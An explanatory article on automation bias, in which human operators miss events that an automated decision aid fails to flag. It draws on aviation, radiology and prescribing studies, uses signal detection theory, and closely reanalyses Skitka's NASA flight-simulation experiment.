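# Errors of omission when automated decision aids miss events

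## What an error of omission is and how it differs from an error of commission

A decision aid is a system that monitors data and alerts or advises a person, who makes the final decision. Examples include collision warnings in cockpits, software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays, and spell-checkers. These aids often improve people's work, but they sometimes fail, and their failures lead to two kinds of human error.

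One flight simulation shows both kinds of error. The screen has gauges in one corner, and when a pointer drifts into its red zone, the operator has ten seconds to press that gauge's button. An automated aid elsewhere on the screen normally displays a prompt to do so. The operator makes an error of omission if a pointer enters the red, the aid displays no prompt, and the operator, busy with a joystick and a moving target, doesn't press the button. Pressing the button when the aid reports a gauge in the red but its pointer is in the normal range is an error of commission. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes experiments that put student volunteers in both situations. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so checking the gauge would have shown them what to do both times.

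A person makes an omission error by failing to respond to a real event because the aid did not flag it, although other information showed it. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong alert or instruction from the aid, although other information contradicts it. Skitka also counts people who follow the aid without looking at the other information. Both definitions include the condition about other information because without it, every failure of an aid would count as an error by its user.

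An automated aid can flag a real event (a hit), fail to flag one (a miss), raise an alert when there is no event (a false alarm), or correctly give no alert when there is no event. In each case the operator can respond or do nothing, which makes eight outcomes.

| What the aid does | Operator responds | Operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: real event, alert | Correct response | Ignored alert |
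| Miss: real event, no alert | Operator catches the event alone | Omission error |
| False alarm: no event, alert | Commission error | Operator rightly dismisses the alert |
| Correct silence: no event, no alert | Operator's own false alarm | Correct inaction |

Two of the bad outcomes in the table are neither omission nor commission errors, because the aid was right in both cases. An operator who ignores a correct alert misses a real event, and an operator who acts when nothing is wrong and the aid is silent raises a false alarm.

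To avoid an error of commission after a false alarm, the operator can check the specific gauge the alarm refers to when it goes off. Avoiding an error of omission requires the operator to keep monitoring everything, even during long periods when nothing is wrong, because there is no cue when the aid misses an event.

Errors of omission and commission also leave different evidence. In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper on AI in clinical decisions, Karraz and Shahin (2026) observe that investigators can find a wrong recommendation in the system's log. When an aid's miss leads a doctor to miss a diagnosis, the incident record shows only the doctor's oversight. They argue this from theory and a thought experiment about lung nodules, without incident data, but it would plausibly happen wherever a hospital logs only the alerts.

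### Reliance and compliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two ways of following an aid, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting because the aid has raised an alert, and reliance is taking no action because it has not. Suppose a cockpit has a warning light for ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who turns on the carburettor heat when the light comes on is complying with it, and one who flies on without considering ice while the light is off is relying on it.

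Neither reliance nor compliance is a fault in itself. A warning light is usually right, and a pilot who constantly second-guessed it would get little from having it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that, in Meyer's terms, undue reliance leads to omission errors and undue compliance leads to commission errors. They add that inaction is reliance only if the operator holds back because the aid gave no warning. This makes omission errors harder to count, because an operator who was looking out of the window and would have missed the event with or without an aid was not relying on it.

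The distinction grew out of an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students judged visual signals using a warning indicator that was either on or off. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. The results suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions: trust that there is a problem when it gives a warning, and trust that there is none when it doesn't.

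According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, people comply less with alerts as false alarms become more common and rely less on the aid's silence as misses become more common. An aid's reliability, the share of cases it gets right, is not enough to predict which of these will happen. In their experiments, student pilots watched a traffic display with an alert for approaching aircraft. A simple on-off version of the alert correctly classified 60 of 80 aircraft (75%) at each of two settings. At one setting it missed 10 of the 46 real conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. At a more sensitive setting it missed 4 and raised 16 false alarms. A pilot who always took silence to mean there was no conflict would overlook two and a half times as many conflicts at the first setting as at the second. Designers usually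 choose the more sensitive setting because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### Misses that are not omission errors

People also miss errors when they have no automated aid. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students near the end of their medical degrees to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each case included one prescription that the student should have rejected, and students could always consult a drug reference. Students missed the error in 49.1% of cases without an aid, and in 77.8% when an aid was running but did not flag it. By that comparison, students would have missed roughly five of every eight of the errors they missed with the aid even without it, through ordinary lapses of vigilance or gaps in knowledge.

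Even the extra 28.7 percentage points may not be due entirely to the missing alert. Whenever Lyell and colleagues made the aid miss the real error, they also made it raise one false alarm about a safe drug. A student who had just dealt with the false alarm might reasonably have assumed that the aid had flagged the problem in that case and that there was nothing more to look for.

In 8.3% of the cases where the aid correctly flagged the error, students overrode the alert and prescribed the drug. Lyell and colleagues also count these ignored alerts as omission errors, but it is better to treat them separately. People who have experienced too many false alarms start to disregard true ones, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. They comply with the aid too little, and the obvious remedy, an aid that alerts less often, will usually miss more events and so create more chances for omission errors.

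In some workflows, the operator never sees the cases that the aid clears and so cannot catch its misses. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated a "rule-out" system for breast screening, in which a model removes low-risk mammograms before any radiologist sees them. They applied a model called Mirai to 114,229 past examinations. At one of the thresholds they tried, the model would have removed 85,220 examinations, including 223 from patients with cancer. Radiologists had recalled 141 of those 223 patients for further tests. Under rule-out they would have recalled none of them, but this would not be an omission error by the radiologists, because they would never have received the images. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* concerns a similar arrangement for eye images,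 where no ophthalmologist reviews what the AI has passed as negative.

### How to measure an omission rate

Since a single miss does not reveal its cause, researchers have to find omission errors by comparison. The omission rate is the share of the aid's misses that the person misses as well:

omission rate = real events missed by both aid and person ÷ real events missed by the aid

The rate of omission errors is most informative when compared with the rate for people who face the same events without an aid. The difference between the two rates can be attributed to the aid.

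Skitka's experiment measured errors of omission by giving two groups of students the same 100 events, one group with the aid and one without. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, and Skitka counted omissions only on those six. Any response, even pressing the wrong button, was scored as noticing the event, so the measure covers only failures to notice. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

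Commission errors are harder to compare with an unaided baseline. Skitka's study had no such baseline because its unaided students had no false instructions to follow. Lyell and colleagues could construct one because a student may leave out a safe drug even without an alert. Unaided students left out the drug in 7.4% of cases, compared with 64.3% for students who saw a false alarm about it.

The baseline has to come from the same events because the events that an aid misses are often hard for people too. Bernstein and colleagues' figures make this plain. Radiologists had caught 90% of the cancers that the model would have kept for review, and 63% of those it would have ruled out. Anyone who took the radiologists' overall miss rate of 17% as the baseline for the ruled-out group would blame the model for many cancers that radiologists had overlooked by themselves. (The paper's "false omission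 rate" is something else: the share of ruled-out patients who have cancer, 0.26% at this threshold. Its denominator consists almost entirely of healthy people.)

The same caution applies to figures on how often people agree with a wrong aid. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality. They would have missed some of those abnormalities without the AI, but the 70% alone does not show how many. Overall, the readers did better with the AI. Their AUC, a measure of how well they told abnormal images from normal ones, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%, where guessing would score 50%.

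An aid can improve results overall and still raise the omission rate. For example, a hypothetical operator might catch 80 of 100 real events alone, then receive an aid that flags 90 of the 100.

| Events caught | Operator alone | Operator with aid |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 events the aid flags | 72 | 88 |
| The 10 events the aid misses | 8 | 4 |
| All 100 events | 80 | 92 |

With the aid, the operator catches 92 events instead of 80, but misses 60% of the ten unflagged events instead of 20%, so four events that the operator would have caught alone now get through. This is hard to see in the total because only a tenth of the events are unflagged, and it becomes easier to overlook as the aid improves and leaves fewer events unflagged. Skitka's students show the same pattern. Those with the aid did somewhat better over all 100 events and far worse on the six it failed to flag.

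Whether the trade is worth making depends on which events are among the ten. Most people would accept it if those events were random, but they may have something in common. Alberdi and colleagues raise the possibility of a medical aid that lowers the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. In security, the equivalent would be a way of approaching a fence that the aid does not recognise, which an intruder might look for.

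### Where the terms came from

The terms come from aviation research of the 1990s, much of it by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in collaboration with NASA. They and their colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They called the resulting errors automation bias, which they defined as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the aid's output instead of searching and checking for themselves. Automation bias covered both omission and commission errors.

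Not all later authors have kept to this usage. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Karraz and Shahin likewise confine automation bias to active recommendations, and coin "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating an AI's silence as reassurance. They justify the new term partly by arguing that one known remedy, making clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's output, cannot work when there is no recommendation. That seems wrong as a general claim, because a hospital could require a provisional judgement on every case. Clinicians would then also assess the cases the AI did not flag, though this would take more time.

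The wider sense of automation bias is more convenient because a person can skip the same check after an alert or after a silence. The term *complacency* needs more care. Alberdi and colleagues object that it blames operators when the fault may lie in the tool, and they found that computer prompts had harmful effects even among mammogram readers who distrusted the software. Defining complacency as checking the raw information less often than the aid's fallibility warrants avoids most of this problem. Researchers can measure such checking by recording what people look at, and the definition leaves open whether the person was lazy, overloaded or taking a reasonable risk. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

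*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces automation bias from aviation to medicine. It also raises the concern that the fluent, confident wording of generative models may make people more likely to accept their output, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

Omission errors can also occur in physical security. An alarm station operator receives alarms from fences and motion sensors, judges their cause, usually by camera, and calls the guards if necessary. Many are nuisance alarms, which have a real but harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind. An alarm classifier, a machine-learning model that separates probable threats from probable nuisances, can spare the operator much of this work by hiding the alarms it classifies as nuisances. If an intruder gets through while the operator can still open the hidden alarms and check the camera,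 the operator may have made an omission error. If the classifier deletes the alarms and no other display shows the intruder, the operator has not made an omission error, because they had no way to detect the intruder.

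## Why people miss what the aid does not flag

A person can miss an unflagged event by never looking at the information that shows it, or by looking at that information and dismissing it. Alberdi and colleagues describe one route of the first kind and two of the second in a causal graph that ends in a higher rate of human misses. They based the graph on their own study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and on earlier experiments. The graph does not quantify the causal links, and they present the three routes as plausible conjectures, possibly among many others.

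One way people miss what the aid does not flag is *reduced search*. They stop looking before covering everything, for instance by studying the marked areas of a mammogram and skimming the rest.

In *explicit diagnostic misuse*, the person finds the warning sign but gives the aid's output more weight than its designers intended. The mammography software was meant only to draw attention to places on the image. Readers were free to recall a patient whatever it marked, and they were not supposed to reverse a decision to recall because the software had marked nothing. Alberdi and colleagues call this misuse explicit because a reader who did so broke a rule and could know it.

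A person with a *raised threshold* wants stronger evidence than before to act on something the aid has not flagged. This breaks no rule. A reader of medical images working alone might recall a patient with a moderately suspicious spot, to be safe. With the software running, the same reader might provisionally decide against a recall and wait to see whether the software marks the spot. The reader may not notice that they have become less cautious.

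A remedy for one cause of missed events can fail against another. Making readers record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks should restore some of their search, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that the time this takes can cut the search short. It may also do little about a raised threshold, since readers know when they make the provisional decision that the marks are still to come.

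### Which causes need trust

Most of the causes of omission errors in the graph can operate even when the operator has no trust in the aid, though people often attribute these errors to too much trust.

Time pressure is the clearest case. A more sensitive aid misses fewer events but can make its operator miss more, because it usually raises more false alarms and each one takes time to dismiss. Radiologists tend to want an explanation for every mark, and pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine. Responding to each alert leaves less time to search for everything else. Even an operator who thinks the aid is worthless loses this time, and may also miss events that the aid did flag, which excessive trust could not explain.

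Operators of a good aid also learn from experience that when it flags nothing, there is usually nothing to find. Alberdi and colleagues call acting on this "normative reliance", because a perfectly rational decision-maker would do the same. This reliance leads people to search less, especially when they could not check everything properly anyway.

Readers can also have a good reason to raise their threshold for recalling patients. A screening programme that recalls too many patients can no longer cope with the real cancers. A useful aid adds recalls, some correct and some not, so readers have to become stricter somewhere to keep the total down, and unflagged borderline cases are the natural place. They may become too strict, but even if they don't, they will miss some cancers they would have caught without the aid.

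According to Alberdi and colleagues, operators weigh confidence in their own ability against trust in the aid and hand over responsibility for the parts of the task at which the aid seems better. This trust is a feeling, and it can be much stronger or weaker than the aid's record warrants. But people may also hand over responsibility to an aid they don't trust. People tend to work less hard in a group because others share the responsibility, which psychologists call "social loafing", and the mere presence of an aid might have a similar effect. People may also rely on an aid they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have nothing better to go on. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of this with cancers that were hard to detect.

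| Cause | Effect on the operator | Needs trust in the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms and extra output take up time | Searches less | No |
| Silence has usually meant that nothing was there | Searches less | No, only experience of the aid |
| The system can handle only so many alarms | Wants stronger evidence for unflagged events | No, only experience of the aid |
| The aid seems better at the task than the operator | Hands over responsibility | Yes |
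| The aid is there, like a colleague | Hands over responsibility | No |
| The case is uncertain and other information is missing | Leans on the aid's output | No |

The graph shows why a warning not to trust the aid might achieve little, although it doesn't show how often each cause operates. The warning would not help an operator who is short of time, and an operator with an accurate sense of the aid's record would have to disregard that record to follow the warning.

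### Attention as the common factor

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposes a more unified explanation of complacency and automation bias, in which a person with several things to do moves attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. This does no harm until the aid makes a mistake and the person overlooks the information that would have exposed it. How far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists some of the factors that Parasuraman and Manzey identified, including workload, time limits, accountability and whether the aid recommends a specific action or only supports the person's analysis.

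The experiments in the review fit this explanation. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention, and it affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, which suggests that a mistaken belief about the aid is not the whole problem.

The account explains errors less well when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. A defender of the account could reply that a single scan contains many areas that compete for attention. That seems reasonable for a large image, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any task has parts that compete.

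Attention also explains some errors better than others. Jovchevski and colleagues, writing as philosophers, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the aid's alert or lack of one without consulting the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the aid anyway. A shift of attention easily explains the weak form. In the strong form the person did attend to the evidence, and Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the error to undue deference. The raised threshold fits neither form well, because the reader has seen the spot on the mammogram but it is ambiguous, so there is no clear evidence to override.

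Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude some errors from automation bias, such as those made by an operator with an unreasonable workload. If nobody could have checked everything, failing to check one particular thing is not obviously a bias.

### When checking less is sensible

According to Alberdi and colleagues, Neville Moray objected that the word *complacency* blames operators for faults in their tools. Wickens and Dixon also doubted that reduced vigilance was the right explanation. They suggested that operators know the aid is imperfect but choose to depend on it anyway to save attention for other tasks, particularly when they are busy.

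Simple arithmetic supports them. Looking at the raw information is worthwhile if the chance of finding an event, multiplied by the benefit of catching it, outweighs the effort of looking. Suppose an event is 18 times less likely when the aid is silent, as in the worked example below. Looking is then no longer worthwhile if its expected benefit was previously less than 18 times the effort. A sensible operator with other work to do could therefore ignore the raw information whenever the aid was silent, and would miss every event that the aid missed.

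If operators reason even roughly like this, they should check more often when the aid misses more. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots. The pilots flew a simulated drone, looked for targets on the ground and watched gauges for failures. Three of the four groups had a sound alert for gauge failures, and the researchers told them whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

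During quiet periods, pilots without an alert spent 13.0% of their viewing time on the gauges. Pilots with a perfect alert spent 5.7%, and those whose alert missed three failures in ten spent 18.6%. Pilots with an alert therefore checked the gauges more when it missed more failures. But those with the unreliable alert also checked more than pilots with no alert, even though the alert left them fewer failures to find. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

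The adjustment was even clearer in an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). Students had to keep a moving target centred while working out whether a gauge was within its safe range. One group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures and never raised a false alarm. The researchers had told these students that the aid would tend to miss failures, and the students overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. They were right to disregard its silence, which gave them almost no information because the aid was silent in 80% of failures and in all normal cases.

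Another group had an aid that caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms. Even while this aid was silent, the students did worse at the tracking task than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge when there was nothing to find. They knew the aid tended to raise false alarms, but not that it caught every failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce not only compliance with an aid's alarms but also reliance on its silence, which in this case was too low.

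It is less clear whether people settle at the best rate of checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a mathematical model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In this model, the best rate of checking does not depend on how reliable the automation is. This is in tension with the argument from limited attention, presumably because the two assign different penalties to checking and to missing an event.

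Checking the raw information less can be rational for an operator and still cause harm, for two reasons. First, checking also tests the aid, so an operator who stops will not find out if the aid starts to miss more events, because it gives no signal when it misses one. Second, the operator has to make the effort to check, but someone else may suffer most of the harm from a missed event. If the employer mainly rewards some other task, it may be quite rational for the operator to neglect the raw information, even though that is a problem for the employer.

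### Signal detection theory and a worked example

The argument so far concerns whether to look. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much the absence of an alert should influence what a person concludes after looking.

The theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number for how much the case looks like an event. Real events have higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap because a harmless case can look alarming and a real event can look faint. The usual version represents the groups as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect.

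The person declares an event when the evidence exceeds a response threshold. A lower threshold catches more events and raises more false alarms. To choose the best one, it helps to express the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times more probable the evidence must be if there is an event than if there is none. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best value is:

β = (chance of no event ÷ chance of an event) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

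Suppose that one case in 100 is an event, that a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that the observer has a d′ of 2. The rarity of events and the greater harm of a miss cancel out, so the best β is 1, a neutral threshold halfway between the two peaks. At this threshold, the observer catches 84% of events and raises a false alarm in 16% of the other cases.

With an aid that flags 95% of events and 10% of non-events, 100,000 cases would include 50 unflagged events (out of 1,000) and 89,100 unflagged non-events (out of 99,000). An event is therefore present in 50 of the 89,150 unflagged cases, or about 1 in 1,780. The odds of an event in an unflagged case are 18 times lower than without the aid (90% divided by 5%), so the best β rises from 1 to 18.

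For a given β, the threshold on the evidence scale is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, measured from the peak of the non-events. It rises from 1.00 to 2.45 after a silence. After an alert it drops to −0.13, because 1 in 11 flagged cases is an event, so it makes sense to act on weak evidence.

| | Observer alone | With aid, after silence | With aid, after an alert | With aid, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,780 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100 |
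| Best β | 1 | 18 | 0.11 | |
| Events caught | 84% | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 0.7% | 55% | 6% |

With the aid, the observer catches more events overall and raises far fewer false alarms, but catches 33% of the events the aid does not flag, down from 84% without it. Of the 50 events the aid misses, the observer catches 16 instead of 42.

An observer who kept the neutral threshold when the aid was silent would catch the other 26 events but raise about 13,500 more false alarms. Because a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, catching 26 events justifies only about 2,500 of them, so the observer would do worse overall.

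The aid alone would also have caught 95% of events. The observer catches about 16 events that the aid missed but wrongly dismisses about 16 that it flagged, so the two effects cancel out. Almost all of the observer's contribution is in rejecting false alarms, which fall from 10% to 6%. Keeping a human in the loop to catch the aid's misses would therefore do very little to reduce the number of missed events, even if the human were ideal.

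### When the aid and the person find the same events hard

The calculation assumes that, among events and among non-events, the aid's verdict is independent of how a case looks to the observer. This means that the events the aid misses must look no fainter than the ones it flags.

Events that an aid misses will often be harder than other events for the observer to detect. The aid and the observer may be looking at the same blurred image, and an event that is faint for one is likely to be faint for the other. Suppose the observer's d′ for the unflagged events is 1 instead of 2. The observer would catch only 50% of them even without an aid, and only 7% with the threshold that was best for silent cases in the example. An observer who knew that unflagged events tend to look faint would do best to raise the threshold further, and would then catch fewer than 1%.

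Shared difficulty therefore makes the person a weaker backup to the aid. If the observer examined every case at the neutral threshold, and their misses were independent of the aid's, the two together would miss 0.8% of events (5% of 16%). Because the unflagged events are fainter, they would instead miss 2.5%. Shared difficulty also raises the omission rate even if the observer's attitude doesn't change.

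An aid may instead miss events that people find obvious. If d′ for those events is 3, the ideal observer still catches about 70% of them when the aid gives no alert. An aid whose weaknesses differ from its user's is safer than one whose only advantage is a slightly lower miss rate.

Alberdi and colleagues add that people's reactions, like the aid's performance, vary between kinds of case. An experienced user might learn to rely heavily on the aid for some kinds of event and hardly at all for others, which would help if the user knew where the aid was weak. Alberdi and colleagues also warn that the rare, difficult events may do the most damage. In the worked example, the aid helps the observer catch about 135 flagged events they would have missed alone, but leads them to miss 26 unflagged events they would have caught. If missing an unflagged event did more than about five times as much harm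 as missing a flagged one, the aid would increase the total harm from missed events.

### How much of an omission rate is bias

The ideal observer in the example misses 67% of unflagged events, compared with 16% when working alone. An experiment would show that the aid had raised the miss rate by 51 percentage points, even though none of the increase would be due to bias.

An observed omission rate thus has up to three parts: the events the person would have missed without the aid, the additional events that even an ideal user of the aid would miss, and the rest, which is the only part that should be called bias. Good experiments subtract the unaided miss rate, which removes the first part but leaves the other two mixed together. The 28.7 percentage points that Lyell and colleagues found among medical students are therefore best read as an upper limit on bias in that task.

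Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared real people with an ideal user. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with a split of 52% to 48%. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told them how accurate it was. After every trial, they learned whether they had been right.

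The analysis treated orange as the event and blue as its absence. When the aid's verdict was blue, an ideal user would have moved the threshold 1.19 standard deviations above neutral. Participants moved it about half as far, by 0.60 on average. A person with a d′ of 2, roughly the participants' level, would catch 84% of events at the neutral threshold, 66% at 0.60 and 42% at 1.19. The aid's blue verdicts therefore made people miss more events, but considerably fewer than if they had used the aid perfectly. By the strict definition, participants were not biased towards the aid and, if anything, gave it too little weight.

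The participants did better with the aid than alone, but this caution kept them from doing as well as they would have by copying its answer every time. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, which they could have used to identify its less certain negative verdicts. They seem to have ignored the number, since people who never saw it did just as well.

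*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes such behaviour as "sluggish" because people move the threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) found that the shortfall depends on the quality of the aid. People's use of a 60% reliable aid was close to ideal, because such an aid deserves little weight. With 85% and 96% reliable aids, their performance improved but fell far short of what was possible.

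These results are strong evidence against the idea that people generally give an aid's verdict too much weight. They tell us much less about whether having an aid makes people search less. Participants had the image in front of them on every trial, could take as long as they liked, and had no other task. Half of the images were events, whereas events are rare in most monitoring work. The aid also reported when it found no event, and people may react differently to an aid that stays silent. Finally, the computer generated the aid's evidence separately from the image, so by design the aid's errors were unrelated to how the image looked.

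It is also uncertain whether the participants were moving a threshold. The data from the 2017 experiments were fitted equally well by a model in which people who disagree with the aid give in to it a fixed proportion of the time, however strong their own evidence is. Bartlett and McCarley favour the threshold, partly because the alternative requires people to differ enormously in how often they give in, but they suggest a better test, which is to vary how strong the events are. A person with a raised threshold will still catch an unmistakable event that the aid has missed, whereas a person who gives in at a fixed rate will dismiss the obvious events they notice about as often as the subtle ones, which would be hard to defend as rational.

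The most useful measure of reduced search is how often people look at the raw information when the aid flags nothing. Researchers can record this with eye tracking, or by hiding the information behind a button and counting the clicks. They then have to compare it with the best rate for that task, which depends on how common events are, how often the aid misses them, how much effort a look takes, and how much harm a miss does. People who check less often than that are complacent in the sense used here. If people check at about the best rate and still miss events, the cause is the aid or their workload.

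Few experiments report all of these figures, but some make the question simpler. In Skitka's simulation the gauges were always accurate, so a raised threshold could not have made a student miss a red pointer they had looked at. The students' extra misses must have come almost entirely from not looking, or from looking without taking in what they saw. Whether that was a bias depends on how much glancing at the gauges would have worsened their tracking.

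## Flight-simulation experiments with and without an aid

Half of the students in Skitka's simulation had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. Watching the gauges didn't measurably harm their tracking. They kept the moving target centred about as well as the students with the aid did, even though they also caught nearly all of the six events that the aid failed to flag.

The 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds, after two five-minute practice flights with feedback. Besides tracking the target and watching four gauges, they followed their aircraft on a map and pressed a button to simulate a radio report to a control tower whenever it passed a coloured triangle. The eight flights contained 100 events, an average of one every 40 seconds. In 56 events, a single gauge went into the red. In another 22, three gauges did so at once and required a reset.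 The remaining 22 were triangles on the map.

The aid gave the students who had it a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. Skitka spread both kinds of failure evenly over the three types of event. When asked afterwards, all of these students remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Three of the 40 said that the aid was completely reliable, but they also estimated that it had sometimes failed.

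### Results by type of event

| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" in the table follows from the totals. Students without an aid had no wrong prompts to follow and seem to have received full marks for those six events.

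With the aid, students handled about 11 more of the correctly prompted events, but roughly two fewer of the unflagged events and four fewer of those with a wrong prompt, a net gain of five. If these rates had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five, with the failures split evenly between missing and wrong prompts. They probably would not have stayed the same, because people tend to check more when an aid fails more often, as the student drone pilots did.

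Skitka notes that students with the aid performed almost exactly as well as the aid itself, at 88%. This is partly a coincidence. A student who obeyed every prompt and otherwise did nothing would have scored 88%. The students mishandled about five of the correctly prompted events and caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, so the two roughly cancelled out. If they had handled the 12 failures as well as the students without an aid did, they would have scored about 95%.

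The NASA report is inconsistent about its most important number, the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events. It gives a "65% accuracy rate", but an average of 2.44 misses means that they caught 59%. The lower figure must be right, because the three averages for aided students add up to their overall score of 88.67 only if they caught 3.56 of the six. The students averaged 3.92 commission errors out of six, which is 65%, so the report probably uses the commission rate by mistake. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the journal version of the study in 1999. An account of it in the trade publication Aviation Today gave error rates of 41% for omissions and 65% for commissions, which match the averages.

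Individual students differed widely from those averages. Of the 39 whose commission errors Skitka counted, nine followed the wrong prompt all six times and only one never did. For omissions, the variance in Skitka's statistical test implies a standard deviation of roughly two misses among the aided students. If they had all had the same 41% chance of missing each unflagged event, the standard deviation would have been about 1.2. Some students must therefore have missed most of the six events while others missed few or none.

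### What the comparison establishes

Skitka wanted to know whether omission errors are just lapses of attention that would occur without automation. Students without an aid missed 0.18 events on average, while those with one missed 2.44. Ordinary lapses therefore account for only about 7% of the aided students' misses, and the aid's presence caused the rest. This result is much clearer than the one from the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which ordinary lapses could explain more than half of the misses.

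The comparison between students with and without an aid is cleaner partly because the six events were easy to notice. An aid cannot make people miss events they would have missed anyway. If students without an aid had caught only half the events, the aid could have raised the miss rate by at most 50 percentage points. The simulated aid failed on events the experimenters chose, whereas a real aid often fails on events that are also hard for people to see. The 38-point increase is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with faint or ambiguous events.

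Students without the aid caught 97% of these six events but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 others. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because any button press counted as noticing one of the six events, while the other 88 required the right button. The six may also have been easier than the rest. Neither possibility undermines the comparison between the groups, but both are reasons not to treat 3% as a typical miss rate for people working without an aid.

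The ten-second limit matters too, because a late response counted as a miss. A student who looked at the gauges every ten seconds would catch every gauge event, while one who looked every 17 seconds would miss 41% of the unflagged ones. If the gauges had stayed red for a minute, both students would have caught every event. The students' omission rate is therefore consistent with their checking the gauges somewhat less often, and doesn't show that they stopped checking.

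Several other features of the experiment limit how far the result applies:

- The participants were undergraduates who took part for course credit, and nothing happened to them or anyone else if they missed an event.
- The flights lasted 67 minutes in total. People who use an aid for years have far more experience of its silence being correct, and also more chances to learn where it fails.
- Events came every 40 seconds. In many monitoring jobs they are much rarer, and people working without an aid would probably miss more than 3% of them.
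- The tracking task needed constant attention, which gave students a reason to look away from the gauges.

Most of these could raise or lower the omission rate, so the experiment is better evidence that an aid can cause omission errors than of how often it will do so elsewhere.

### Whether the students gained anything by checking less

Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between students with the aid and students without it. If the students with the aid were sensibly checking less to save attention for other work, they should have tracked better, because the other work in this simulation was mainly tracking. The two groups also rated the experiment as equally difficult and reported equal effort.

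A non-significant difference between two groups of about 40 doesn't rule out a small benefit. Reading the prompts may also have used up the attention that students saved on the gauges. But students without an aid watched the gauges, tracked about as well as those with one and did not find the work harder, so it is hard to argue that the gauges took too much effort to watch. This is better evidence of a real bias than a high omission rate alone would be.

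The students had a good reason to attend to the prompts, because the prompts helped. Without them, students mishandled 18% of the 88 routine events. But the students who had prompts mistakenly let them replace the gauges when there was apparently enough time to check both.

### Which students made more errors

After the flights, Skitka asked the students who had used the aid what they thought of it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who believed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors.

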